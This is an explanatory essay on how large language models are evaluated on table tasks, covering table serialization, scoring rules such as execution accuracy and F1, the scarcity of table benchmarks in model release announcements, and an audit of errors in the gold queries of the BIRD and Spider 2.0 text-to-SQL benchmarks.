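# Evaluating large language models on tables: what is tested, what has been missed, and what the scores show

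## Tables, table tasks and how a model is scored on them

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write text in reply to a prompt. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which consist of a fixed set of questions, a gold answer to each that counts as correct, and a rule for scoring what a model writes. Many benchmarks test prose and computer code. Much professional work uses tables, such as a bookkeeper's spreadsheet or a shop's database, but tests of that work have long concentrated on two tasks. In text-to-SQL, a model turns a question in ordinary language into a database query. In table question answering, it answers a question from a given table. People who work with tables also check whether two records describe the same customer, look for mistyped values, write formulas and reshape one table into another.

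Four orders from an invented shop are enough to illustrate most of this.

| order_id | customer | items | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Ada | 2 | 30 |
| 102 | Ben | 5 | 12 |
| 103 | Ada | 1 | 45 |
| 104 | Cleo | 3 | 20 |

### Kinds of table

The orders form a relational table. Each row holds one record, here an order, and each column holds one attribute of it. The sequence of rows and columns has no meaning, so the table would record the same four sales if order 104 were at the top or `total` came before `customer`. Codd designed the relational model this way because, as he argued in *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks* (1970), people who use a database should not have to know how the machine arranges the data. Most databases still follow his model.

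A web table is whatever an author has put between table tags on a web page. It may be a clean list of records, or it may have a title in the first row, footnote marks attached to the numbers and a line of totals at the bottom. Web designers have also often used table tags just to position things on the page. For *WebTables*, Cafarella, Halevy and colleagues extracted 14.1 billion HTML tables from Google's crawl of the web and estimated that 154 million of them, about 1%, held good relational data. Benchmark builders still draw heavily on the web. Of the 61,763 tables that Xing, He and colleagues (2025) collected for *MMTU*, a benchmark of 25 table tasks, 75% came from the web, 18% were database-style relational tables and only 7% came from spreadsheets.

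People can arrange data more freely in a spreadsheet. If the shop kept its orders in Excel, the cell below the last total might display 107 but contain the formula `=SUM(D2:D5)`. Ada's name might be in one merged cell that spans the rows of both her orders, and the customers' addresses might be on another sheet. A program that reads only the displayed values loses the formula. A program that treats every row as a complete record reads Ada's second order as having no customer.

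In *LTEM*, Kim, Kang and Jung (2026) built 1,089 artificial tables of increasing complexity and asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions about them. Average accuracy fell when tables had merged cells, and fell again when headers had sub-headers. But the more complex tables were also larger, from about 6 rows by 3 columns for plain tables with headers to about 9 by 7 for those with sub-headers, so structure may not explain the whole drop.

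### Writing a table as a line of text

To put the orders into a text prompt, somebody has to write the grid as one long string of characters, a step known as serialization. In CSV, the plainest format, commas separate the values and each row takes a line:

```
order_id,customer,items,total
101,Ada,2,30
102,Ben,5,12
103,Ada,1,45
104,Cleo,3,20
```

JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, repeats the column name beside every value:

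```
[{"order_id": 101, "customer": "Ada", "items": 2, "total": 30},
 {"order_id": 102, "customer": "Ben", "items": 5, "total": 12},
 {"order_id": 103, "customer": "Ada", "items": 1, "total": 45},
 {"order_id": 104, "customer": "Cleo", "items": 3, "total": 20}]
```

The line breaks help people read the table, but to a model they are characters in the sequence like any others. Everything about Ben's order is in one short stretch of the CSV, `102,Ben,5,12`, but nothing there shows whether 5 or 12 is the number of items he bought. A model has to work out that 5 is in third position and go back to the header line to see what the third position means. Adding up the totals is harder still, because three unrelated values separate each total from the next, and in a table of fifty columns there would be forty-nine. JSON removes the need to count positions, but it makes the text longer and puts the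 totals even further apart.

Older models did very badly at this. In *Table-GPT*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) deleted one cell from each of 1,000 real tables and asked GPT-3.5 to locate the gap. It named the right row 87% of the time and the right column 30% of the time, even though the separators around the empty cell were left in place. Li and colleagues attributed this to training on one-dimensional text. But every row in their test began with a label, while each column's name appeared only at the top, so distance from the label could explain the result just as well as vertical direction does.

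Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, separated these explanations by writing identical tables row by row and column by column. The column-by-column text put each column's name next to its values. A model had to find a row by its value in one column and return the value from another. On tables of 64 rows and 4 columns, accuracy was 42 to 54 percentage points higher with row-by-row text. On tables of 4 rows and 64 columns, it was 35 to 59 points higher with column-by-column text. The wrong answers also changed with the layout. When one of the models read the wide tables row by row, its answer came from the correct row in 69% of cases and from the correct column in 4%. Columns therefore seem hard to read largely because the usual formats write tables row by row. The three models were small, at about 3 billion parameters,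 and the tables were synthetic, so gaps of this size may well not carry over to a leading model.

The bias towards rows also appears in other tests. In *ViTaB-A* (2026), models that read both text and images had to point to the part of a table that supports an answer. They identified the right row 1.3 to 2 times as often as the right column when the table was a picture or in Markdown, a text format that separates columns with vertical bars. JSON was the exception, which fits the idea that a label beside each value helps. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) likewise reports slightly better answers from JSON than from Markdown, although JSON used more tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes).

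Format now matters much less for strong models. Xing and colleagues found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 did about equally well with Markdown, CSV and JSON and somewhat worse with HTML. GPT-5 also scored 92% on a test of finding a fact hidden in a large table. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), 7 of 11 agents (models that search and use tools on their own) did slightly better with HTML than with Markdown. Kim and colleagues tested six formats and found that scores for five of them were within half a percentage point of one another, although an average table took 392 tokens in HTML and 149 in CSV. However, they kept only questions that two small models could already answer correctly, which may have removed some questions where format makes a difference. Format mattered far more when a model had to write a table. Similarity to the reference table averaged 0.91 in HTML and 0.55 in Markdown, which has no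 notation for merged cells.

Very large tables do not fit into a prompt. *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that long inputs get truncated and lose data, and that researchers respond by sampling the rows or columns that carry the key information. But a model cannot calculate the exact total of all the orders from a sample of them. A model that writes a program avoids this problem because the computer reads the whole column.

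### Queries, programs and formulas

SQL is the standard language for putting questions to a relational database. The user describes the result and leaves the searching to the database software. The question of how much Ada has spent becomes

```
SELECT SUM(total) FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Ada';
```

and the answer is 75.

A join combines two tables by matching values. Suppose the shop also has a table `customers`, with the columns `name` and `city`. This query lists each order with its customer's city:

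```
SELECT order_id, city FROM orders JOIN customers ON orders.customer = customers.name;
```

Whoever writes it has to know that `customer` in one table means the same as `name` in the other. That is obvious with two small tables, but finding such matches among hundreds of cryptically named columns is a separate task.

Pandas is a library for the programming language Python, and analysts often use it in notebooks, documents that mix code with its results. Ada's spending in Pandas is

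```
orders.loc[orders["customer"] == "Ada", "total"].sum()
```

A real program might chain dozens of such steps, dropping duplicates or turning rows into columns along the way. In a spreadsheet the same calculation fits in one cell:

```
=SUMIF(B2:B5, "Ada", D2:D5)
```

The formula identifies data by cell position, while SQL and Pandas identify it by name. It searches cells B2 to B5 for "Ada" and adds up the values in column D from the matching rows. If the formula used `D1:D4` by mistake, it would still return a number, but the number would be wrong.

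### Four ways to score an answer

The simplest scoring rule compares the model's answer with the gold answer character by character. If the gold answer is "75", the rule rejects "75.00", "£75" and "Ada spent 75", all of which are right. Evaluators therefore loosen the rule, and how far they loosen it can change the score considerably. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) sorts a Gemini model's replies to 1,988 questions about Wikipedia tables by the kind of match. In 976 cases the reply matched exactly or as a number. Another 322 replies matched only loosely, because the wording was close or because the gold answer appeared inside a longer sentence. The model scores 49% if only the first group counts as correct and 65% if both do. However, a loose rule can also accept a reply that doesn't settle on an answer, such as "either 75 or 107", because it contains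 the gold answer.

Comparing text is a poor way to score code. The conditions `total >= 20` and `NOT total < 20` select the same orders, but a string comparison would treat them as different. Evaluators instead run the model's program and compare its result with that of the gold program. In text-to-SQL, execution accuracy is the share of questions on which the two results agree. A wrong program can still pass by chance, as `total > 12` would on these four orders.

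Many table tasks have a set as their answer: the cells that contain errors, say, or the pairs of columns that belong together. Here partial credit makes sense. Precision is the share of reported items that are right, and recall is the share of right items that the model reported. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the question "Which orders came to 20 or more?", the gold answer might be 101, 103 and 104, and a model might return 101 and 102. One of the model's two items is right, so precision is 1/2. It found one of the three right items, so recall is 1/3. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 1/2 × 1/3 divided by 5/6, or 0.4, where an all-or-nothing comparison would give zero. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model gains little by listing everything. In a table of 1,000 orders with three right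 ones, a model that lists all 1,000 has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.003. The ordinary average of those is about 0.5, but F1 is 0.006.

F1 is also more informative than accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, when one answer is far more common than the other, as in error detection or the search for duplicate records. In these tasks, accuracy mostly reflects how rare the less common answer is. For example, a model might have to label each of the 1,000 orders as correct or mistyped, when 20 of them contain a mistyped total. A model that answers "correct" every time is right on 980 orders, so its accuracy is 98%, though it finds no errors. A second model finds 15 of the 20 errors, misses 5 and raises 15 false alarms. It also makes 20 mistakes, so its accuracy is the same. Its precision is 15/30 and its recall 15/20, which gives an F1 of 0.6, while the first model's F1 is 0.

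Some table tasks have no single correct answer. A manager who asks for a short summary of the week's orders, for example, would accept many different ones. Evaluators write a rubric for such tasks, a list of criteria such as "gives the correct overall total" and "mentions no order that does not exist", and a person or another language model grades the answer against it. In *TOPBENCH*, Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a judge model rate the logic of written answers on a five-point scale and scored the numbers in the answers separately. On questions that required comparing two cases, GPT-5.2 without access to code earned 0.76 for logic and 0.22 for the accuracy of its estimates (both on a scale from 0 to 1). A grader that looks only at coherence can evidently give a high score to a wrong answer. Such doubts also affect which tasks researchers test. Xing and colleagues left table summarization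 out of their benchmark because it lacks a unique correct answer.

### Answering from a table and predicting from one

The answers to all the questions so far follow from the table. Tabular prediction is the task of estimating values that don't, such as how much a new customer will spend on an order of four items. A statistician would train a model on past orders, with `total` as the target column and the other columns as inputs, and apply it to the new case. Tabular prediction is a separate field with its own methods and benchmarks.

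*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) gives the field a standard comparison. Its 51 datasets, chosen from 1,053 used in earlier research, represent real prediction tasks. The target column is fixed in advance, and the task includes no question in words. The scores are different as well. For numerical targets, TabArena uses root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of an error. For yes-or-no targets, it uses ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For targets with more than two classes, it uses log-loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions.

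The leading systems for predicting the values in a column are neural networks built specifically for tables, rather than chatbots. On standard datasets, these networks have overtaken gradient-boosted trees, which were the default choice for decades. Gradient-boosted trees are large collections of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a network with 220 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model has. It accepts up to a million training rows and belongs to the family that ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena. Because it fills in a target column and does not write queries or explain spreadsheets, its rank is no guide to how well GPT-5 would do those other tasks.

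Users can ask an ordinary question about a table that requires a prediction without stating that it does. Ji and colleagues wrote 779 such questions, each with a table of past cases. One example is what bill a 51-year-old man with a given body mass index should expect. Models often searched the table for a matching person when they should have made a prediction. When the prompt named the target column, described the inputs and stated the type of task, Qwen3-Instruct's score on questions about a single case rose from 0.43 to 0.56. The best language model on those questions, Gemini 3 Flash with code, scored 0.66 without such hints. A system that chose among conventional predictors scored 0.76, but it received the target and the person's details in structured form.

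## How much model evaluation concerns tables, and why it has been so little

Researchers have at least dozens of table datasets, so it is hard to argue that table work is under-measured for lack of benchmarks. There is better evidence that the testing is narrow and that laboratories seldom run table benchmarks on new models. Most tests of language models on tables have kept to a few kinds of task, and the score tables that OpenAI and Anthropic published with major models in 2026 contain no public table benchmark.

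### The comparison with text and code

Xing and colleagues argue that evaluations of table tasks are "scarce" and mostly limited to text-to-SQL and table question answering. They contrast these with the benchmarks that model builders have used to track their progress. GLUE collects nine language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from law to physics. GPQA asks graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. SWE-bench gives a model real bug reports from open-source software and checks whether its repair passes the project's own tests. When one of these tests becomes too easy for models, someone usually writes a harder one, as happened with SuperGLUE and MMLU-Pro.

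The MMTU paper adds that the gap holds back the models as well as our knowledge of them, since builders tend to improve what they can measure. Its own results support this only weakly. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 51% on MMTU, while OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, before the benchmark, scored 69%. Models therefore got much better at these tasks while hardly anyone was measuring them, presumably because general gains in reasoning and coding carried over. They might have improved faster with a benchmark to aim at, but the scores can't show that.

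### Many datasets, few kinds of task

"Scarce" seems an odd word for table datasets, since Xing and colleagues built MMTU by combining 52 existing ones. More must exist, because they discarded datasets with synthetic tables and whole tasks that lack a single correct answer. They also set apart several spreadsheet benchmarks, which they considered too small and too tied to one file format. Researchers are still adding tests, including those by Kim and colleagues and by Ji and colleagues, both from 2026.

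However, much of the material for testing table skills, though available for years, was not in a form that researchers could give directly to GPT-4. A typical dataset for entity matching, the task of deciding whether two rows describe the same thing, consists of pairs of product records, each labeled "yes" or "no". Database researchers made such datasets to compare matching algorithms, which need no instructions in words. To test a chatbot on them, somebody has to write an instruction, convert the tables to text and decide how to read the reply.

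There is better evidence that coverage is narrow. Xing and colleagues count only six of the 25 tasks in MMTU as belonging to categories already used to test large models. These are text-to-SQL, table question answering, checking a statement against a table, and three tasks that link a table's cells and columns to a knowledge base (a large store of facts about people, places and things). The other 19 include much of a data engineer's daily work, such as working out which columns connect a set of tables, spotting mistyped values, or turning a messy report into a relational table.

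That count depends on how finely one divides the tasks. Linking to a knowledge base, for example, counts as three tasks, while text-to-SQL counts as one. Not all 19 were new to language models, either, since researchers had tried GPT-3 on matching records and filling in missing values as early as 2022. Xing and colleagues are more accurate when they write at one point that most of their tasks have not "traditionally" been used to evaluate such models. The earlier trials were separate experiments on one or two models and did not become a standard test for new ones.

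In another respect, 25 tasks may be too few. Xing and colleagues took them from published research, and acknowledge that this leaves out tasks that matter in practice but that researchers have not studied, or for which nobody has good labelled data. Their example is changing a table step by step over several turns of conversation, which is how many people now use an assistant in a spreadsheet. They also give no figures on how often professionals do each task. So older tests clearly covered a small part of the research literature on tables, but how small a part of actual table work they covered is unknown.

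### What laboratories report at a release

Laboratories usually publish a page of scores when they release a model, and their choice of tests shows what they want customers and competitors to judge it by. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a flagship model of 2026, has 40 rows of scores under nine headings, from coding to health, but none is for a public test of SQL, table question answering or spreadsheets. It still includes GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, although that test barely separates the six models compared, which all score between 92.6% and 96.0%. Another row is for accuracy in transcribing string quartet sheet music.

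Two sets of internal tasks come closest to testing work with tables. On data science, GPT-6 Astra scored 40.9%, up from 30.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On database migration (moving data and the code that depends on it to a different system), it scored 63.9%, up from 42.7%. Both kinds of work involve tables, and migration probably requires skills that text-to-SQL benchmarks don't test. But the announcement does not describe the tasks, so readers cannot tell how many of the failures came from misreading a table rather than from a faulty script.

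OpenAI does promise in the announcement that the model will make polished spreadsheets that match a user's templates. The demonstrations include an "Excel competition" and one with Power BI, Microsoft's program for building reports from business data. A demonstration shows that the model succeeded at least once, but not how often it fails.

Anthropic's choice of tests is similar. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced the company's strongest generally available model on November 9. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists data analysis and financial analysis among the model's main uses and compares it with other models on 14 benchmarks. None of the 14 is identified by name as a test of SQL, table questions or spreadsheets. The closest are AutomationBench, on business workflows, AA-Briefcase, on general knowledge work, and Chartography, in which a model reads charts from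 pictures. Reading charts is a related skill, but whoever made the chart has already done the work on the underlying table.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed eight days later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls the two models "a new standard for professional work". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the improvements include spreadsheets that more closely follow users' templates and the conventions of their field. The scores in that report come from tests of multistep professional work, science, coding and law.

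Some laboratories have reported results on table work. Google reported a score of 70.48% on SpreadsheetBench, a public test of editing real spreadsheets, but the score was for Gemini in Sheets, a feature of its spreadsheet program. DQIndia's *OpenAI launches GPT 5.2 with advanced research capabilities* describes an internal OpenAI test in which a model does a junior investment banker's work. One task is to build a three-statement model, a workbook that links a company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow so that a change in one carries through to the others. GPT-5.2 scored nearly 10 percentage points higher than GPT-5.1 on the test. Laboratories are clearly interested in this kind of work, but there is no public test of it that several of them report for their general models, so buyers cannot compare the results.

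| Release | Examples of text, science and code tests | Nearest thing to a table test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Software engineering tests | Internal test of building financial models |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE | Internal data science and database migration tasks |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierCode 2.0, FrontierSWE v2 | AutomationBench, AA-Briefcase, Chartography |
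| GPT-6.2 Astra | Terminal-Bench-Science, FrontierCode 2.0, a legal test | Agents' Last Exam, on multistep professional work |
| Gemini in Sheets (a product) | – | SpreadsheetBench |

The comparison shows only which results companies put forward as headline scores. Companies also publish further results in long system cards, and they surely run many tests that they never publish, so the comparison can't show that OpenAI doesn't test SQL.

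Broader tests of office work may also include a good deal of table work without labelling it as such. GDPval, which OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2, has judges compare a model's work with that of specialists in 44 occupations, and DQIndia mentions spreadsheets among the outputs that improved. For a company that wants to know whether a model can do an accountant's job, such a test may well be more useful than 25 separate table tasks. But a single score for a whole job doesn't show where the model went wrong. A model that delivers a bad report may have joined two tables on the wrong column or written poor English, and these problems need different fixes.

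### How often the leaderboards change

A benchmark is most useful while people keep running new models on it. In July 2026, MMTU's leaderboard had 26 entries, all dated October 20, 2025, and all listed with the MMTU project itself as the source. GPT-5 ranked first with 69.6%.

MMMU Pro, a set of about 1,700 multiple-choice questions that combine text with images, is a convenient comparison for MMTU. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, ran it on new models for much longer. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* board, last updated on September 1, 2026, has 93 entries. Claude Fable 5.1 is first at 90.64%, and GPT-5, the best model on the MMTU board, is 39th.

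Vals AI has since stopped running MMMU Pro as well, but it did so because models had saturated the benchmark. The twelve best models scored within three percentage points of one another, and several had passed the 88.6% scored by the best human experts. On MMTU, the best model still missed about 30% of the questions. Some of those questions may have had faulty gold answers, but evaluators normally want to keep running a test that leaves models that much room to improve.

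This may have more to do with who runs the tests than with their subject. Vals AI evaluates models as a business, while researchers at a university and at Microsoft built MMTU and have had little reason to spend the next year testing other companies' products. Academic leaderboards on many subjects go out of date in the same way, but general indexes run by companies stay current. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, for example, already lists a score of 65 for the model in the month of its release and ranks it first of 74. It is therefore more informative to compare the subjects that such companies choose to cover.

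Vals AI has chosen subjects by their economic value. In October 2026 its home page, *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, listed finance, software, cybersecurity and healthcare among them, and ranked the best models of 17 laboratories on a combined index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was first with 68.9%, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Max had 58.2%, and the best Chinese model, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro, had 55.2%. The results that Vals AI highlighted for Gemini 4 Argon included a finance test and a programming olympiad. The finance test very likely requires models to read tables in company accounts, but table reading is again only part of a larger task, and the published score doesn't measure it separately.

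Cost is very unlikely to be the reason evaluators avoid MMTU. Xing and colleagues put the price of GPT-5's answers at 1.7 cents a question, or about $490 for all 28,136. Claude Fable 5.2 costs about six times as much per input token and four times as much per output token. If it used the same number of tokens as GPT-5, a full run would cost between $1,900 and $3,100, which is little for a laboratory or a testing company.

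### Why table work gets so little attention

No one appears to have asked model builders why they choose the tests they do. Researchers have stated some possible reasons, and others are inferences from what gets tested.

Xing and colleagues found research on table tasks by searching two decades of papers from conferences on data management (SIGMOD and VLDB), programming languages (PLDI and POPL) and the web (WWW and WSDM). They contrast these with the machine learning and language processing community, whose table benchmarks concentrate on two tasks. A natural inference is that model builders read the database conferences less. That fits the 19 neglected tasks, but it does not explain why text-to-SQL, a database task, became the most tested table task.

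With a small change, this explanation may still hold. Text-to-SQL and table question answering both begin with a question in ordinary language, so language researchers could adopt them as language problems. Entity matching begins with two records, and programming by example, in which a system infers a program from a few input-output pairs, begins with those pairs, so neither looks like a language problem. This too is an inference, but it accounts for both the tasks that language researchers adopted and those they did not.

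The difficulty of grading is better documented. A program that scores a multiple-choice test has to find one letter. Vals AI's prompt for MMMU Pro tells the model to end with the word "Answer" and its choice, but the company still had to adjust its program because some models added formatting. Xing and colleagues explain that multiple choice cannot adequately test most professional table tasks. They had to convert 52 datasets with different layouts, labels and task definitions into one format, run the SQL and Python that models wrote, and compare lists regardless of order. This difficulty is a good explanation for why a broad table benchmark came so late, but it does not justify leaving one out now, since the questions and the grading code are public.

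Many table tasks also lack a single right answer. Xing and colleagues left out summarization and table augmentation, in which a model adds useful new columns or rows, for this reason. But all 19 neglected tasks in MMTU have fixed gold answers, so this doesn't explain their neglect. Laboratories also don't avoid open-ended tests today. Anthropic reports AA-Briefcase results both as a score against a rubric and as an Elo rating, which is calculated from pairwise comparisons. The lack of a single answer was a serious obstacle to testing thousands of replies before language models could act as judges, but it is a much smaller one now.

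SQL is easy to check by running it, which probably helped text-to-SQL become popular. But easy checking was neither enough to make a task popular nor necessary for it. Some neglected tasks are just as easy to check, such as one in which a model sees an input table and an output table and has to write the SQL or Pandas code that turns the first into the second. And table question answering became popular even though its graders often have to compare pieces of text and decide, for example, whether "75" matches "£75".

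The remaining explanation is that builders expect a model that codes well to handle tables well too, and that one able to repair a large software project should be able to clean a spreadsheet. No company says this in its release announcements, so it is again an inference from what the companies test. Xing and colleagues found some evidence for that expectation. The best reasoning model in their study, which works through intermediate steps, beat the best chat model, which answers directly, by about 12 percentage points. After reading the reasoning models' intermediate steps, they attributed this lead partly to strong coding skills and partly to the models' tendency to break a large table into smaller pieces.

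Some of their other results count against it. They sampled ten questions from each task and sorted the models' errors by cause. Failures to understand the table accounted for 38% of the errors, reasoning and coding for 28%, and wrong or invented facts for 18%. The rest had other causes, such as timeouts. In one case a model chose the correct operation for reshaping a table but applied it to the fifth column instead of the sixth because it had miscounted. In another, a model filled a gap with the right person's name but abbreviated it to "D. H. McFadden", although the rest of the column gave full names. Better programming alone would not have prevented the second mistake, since the model would first have had to notice how the column was written.

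A model that is good at SQL is not necessarily good at writing other code for tables. On MMTU's leaderboard, GPT-5 and its chat version score 71.1% and 70.4% on text-to-SQL, but 63.1% and 44.5% on transforming whole tables, which also requires the model to write a program. Wrong gold answers in the SQL benchmarks may hide some of the difference between the two models on text-to-SQL, but the gap of nearly 19 points on table transformation would be hard to predict from a SQL score.

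These figures are for models from 2025. An agent that runs code on the table can look up a column by name instead of counting columns, so coding skill may help more today than it did then. Testing this would require running current agents on the neglected tasks, and in July 2026 the MMTU leaderboard had no results from any model released after October 2025.

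## Text-to-SQL: the most tested table task and the errors in its answer keys

Text-to-SQL is the only table task that researchers have tested heavily. In October 2025, the leaderboard of BIRD, the most used benchmark for the task, listed 100 methods (Jin and Zhu, 2026, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*).

Automatic grading probably helped make the task popular, but it can let a wrong gold query go unnoticed for years, because a program compares only the results of the model's query and the gold query, and nobody has to read either. Jin, Zhu and two colleagues at the University of Illinois checked the gold queries of BIRD and of a newer benchmark, Spider 2.0, and found faults in more than half of the questions they examined.

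### From one Wikipedia table to company databases

WikiSQL, which Zhong, Xiong and Socher released in 2017, has about 80,000 questions on about 24,000 Wikipedia tables. Every query selects one column from a single table, filters the rows and sometimes counts or adds up the results. The query for Ada's spending would fit this pattern, but the one that lists each order with its customer's city would not, because it needs a join.

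Spider (Yu and colleagues, 2018) introduced joins, grouping and queries nested inside other queries. It has about 10,000 questions on 200 databases. The databases are small and tidy, but those in the test set do not appear in the training set, so a system has to work with a schema (the tables, their columns and the links between them) that it was not trained on.

BIRD followed in 2023 with larger and messier data. According to its home page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, BIRD has 12,751 questions on 95 databases, totaling 33.4 GB, that keep many of the irregular values they had in real use. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to reuse the databases for *TQA-Bench* and found that many also lack referential integrity. In the invented shop, this would mean an order from a customer who is missing from the `customers` table. An ordinary join drops such an order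 without warning. Many BIRD questions come with a note of external knowledge, such as that a certain loan requires an account of type "OWNER".

Spider 2.0, from late 2024, uses company databases that often have more than 1,000 columns and run on commercial systems such as Snowflake and BigQuery, each with its own dialect of SQL. Some gold queries are over 100 lines long. *Spider 2.0* reported that an agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3% of the tasks, while the best scores at the time were 91.2% on the original Spider and 73.0% on BIRD.

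Scores on both newer benchmarks have since risen a good deal. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, an August 2026 post by the Illinois team, reports a top BIRD leaderboard score of 82%, up from just below 70% in 2024. Human data engineers and database students scored 92.96%, according to BIRD. BIRD also has a separate track for single models, which restricts retrieval and agent frameworks, according to Google Cloud. By mid-June 2026, Google's Gemini-SQL2 led that track with 80.04%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. GPT-5.5 scored about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 70.9%.

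Native mini leads the Snowflake version of Spider 2.0, Spider 2.0-Snow, with 90.31% on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* site, ahead of an entry from AT&T and RelationalAI with 86.28%. A simple agent built on GPT-4o scored 12.98%. The benchmark's makers designed it to be much harder, but it now has the higher top score. Better systems are surely part of the reason, but the scoring method and changes to the gold answers may also have contributed.

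### What execution accuracy counts

For N questions, execution accuracy (EX) is

EX = (1/N) × Σ 1[R(pᵢ) = R(gᵢ)]

where pᵢ is the query that the model writes for question i, gᵢ is the gold query, and R is the result of running a query on the benchmark's database. The bracket counts as 1 if the two results are equal and as 0 otherwise. BIRD compares results as sets, so neither the order of the rows nor repeated rows affect the score. That is sensible for most questions but too lenient for one that asks for the five best-selling products in descending order. In their own version of BIRD's training data, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ReViSQL*, marked such questions for comparison row by row. They also marked questions such as "list any two papers", to which there are many right answers.

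The formula compares results on one database with one particular set of contents. Suppose somebody asks who placed the largest order in the shop. A common way to write this is to sort the orders and keep the top one:

```
SELECT customer FROM orders ORDER BY total DESC LIMIT 1;
```

A more careful query looks up the highest total and returns everyone who matches it:

```
SELECT customer FROM orders WHERE total = (SELECT MAX(total) FROM orders);
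```

On the shop's four orders, both queries return Ada, whose order 103 came to 45. If Ben also places an order for 45, the careful query returns Ada and Ben, while the short one returns whichever of them the database reaches first. The short query is wrong, but it passes on any database without a tie. If the annotator wrote the short query as the gold answer and the data contain a tie, a model that writes the careful query is marked wrong.

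BIRD announced in July 2023 that it would treat both versions as valid. Even so, Zhu and colleagues name three common hidden faults in the gold queries of BIRD's training set: ignoring ties, letting missing values distort an average, and letting duplicates inflate a count.

A correct query can also be marked wrong because the question has several good answers. *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for "a list of customers", which a query could answer with IDs, names or both. Most scoring programs accept only the columns that the gold query returns. The programs also differ in how they treat row order and empty results, so the same queries can earn different scores in different papers.

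Incorrect queries seem to pass often. The Thinking Machines post shows one written for a BIRD-style question about the average amount a customer spends on book orders. The query averages the prices of single items instead of the totals of orders, but it passes because each of that customer's orders has exactly one item. The team used the program VeriEQL to look for databases on which a model's query and the gold query give different results. During a pilot training run, 32.8% of the queries that had matched the gold result were not equivalent to the gold query. The share that would mislead a real user is probably lower, since some of the differences may depend on data that the database would never hold. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator decide which kinds of data to allow, then generates several test databases on which to compare the two queries.

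Independent work at Google also found undeserved failures. In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) built automatic checks of whether a query fits its question and used them to review the benchmarks BIRD, KaggleDBQA and the original Spider. They traced more than two-thirds of a text-to-SQL system's apparent failures to flawed gold labels.

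### An audit of the gold queries

People had found errors in BIRD from the start. In September 2023, the BIRD team cleaned its development set, the public part that researchers use for local tests. This raised GPT-4's score from 46.35% to 49.15% and ChatGPT's from 37.22% to 42.24%. In the same year, Pourreza and Rafiei found errors in 18.2% of a sample of the training set. Wretblad and colleagues (2024) found them in 49% of the questions on a financial database. The company Arcwise then reviewed BIRD Mini-Dev, 500 examples that the BIRD team had selected from the development set and released in June 2024 as high-quality. Two were duplicates, and Arcwise reported faults in 161 of the other 498, or 32.3%.

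Jin and Zhu audited the same 498 questions, as well as the 121 questions of Spider 2.0-Snow (out of 547) for which the gold SQL was public. They worked in three stages:

1. An AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 examined every item. It could run up to 30 queries of its own on the database to test parts of the gold query, and it then wrote a report on whether the item was wrong or ambiguous.
2. Two of the researchers independently checked each item that the agent had flagged. They ran further queries and looked up facts about the subject. If they disagreed, all four members of the team discussed the item.
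3. When they noticed a recurring mistake, they looked for it in other questions on the same database. For BIRD they also added the errors that Arcwise had found.

The researchers found at least one error in 263 of the 498 BIRD questions (52.8%). The agent flagged 274 questions, and the researchers confirmed errors in 228 of them. Arcwise's list contributed 23 more, and the remaining 12 came from the search for recurring mistakes. In Spider 2.0-Snow, the researchers confirmed 70 of the 79 flagged items and found errors in 76 of 121 overall (62.8%). They sorted the errors into four types, and an item can have more than one.

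| Type of error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gold query does not fit the question | The question excludes the two limits of a range, but the query includes them | 77 | 37 |
| The gold query misreads the data or the schema | The query treats everyone who edited a post as its owner | 152 | 44 |
| The item contains wrong knowledge of the subject | A note equates grades 1 to 12 with "K-12", which includes kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
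| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables | 78 | 18 |

Misread data was the most common type of error in both benchmarks, and it can change an answer greatly. One BIRD question asks what percentage of the trading cards without a power value are in French. The gold query joins the cards to a table of translations, in which a card appears once for every language. It then divides by the number of joined rows instead of the number of cards, which gives 12.97%. Of the 31,053 such cards, 14,892 have a French version, so the correct answer is 47.96%.

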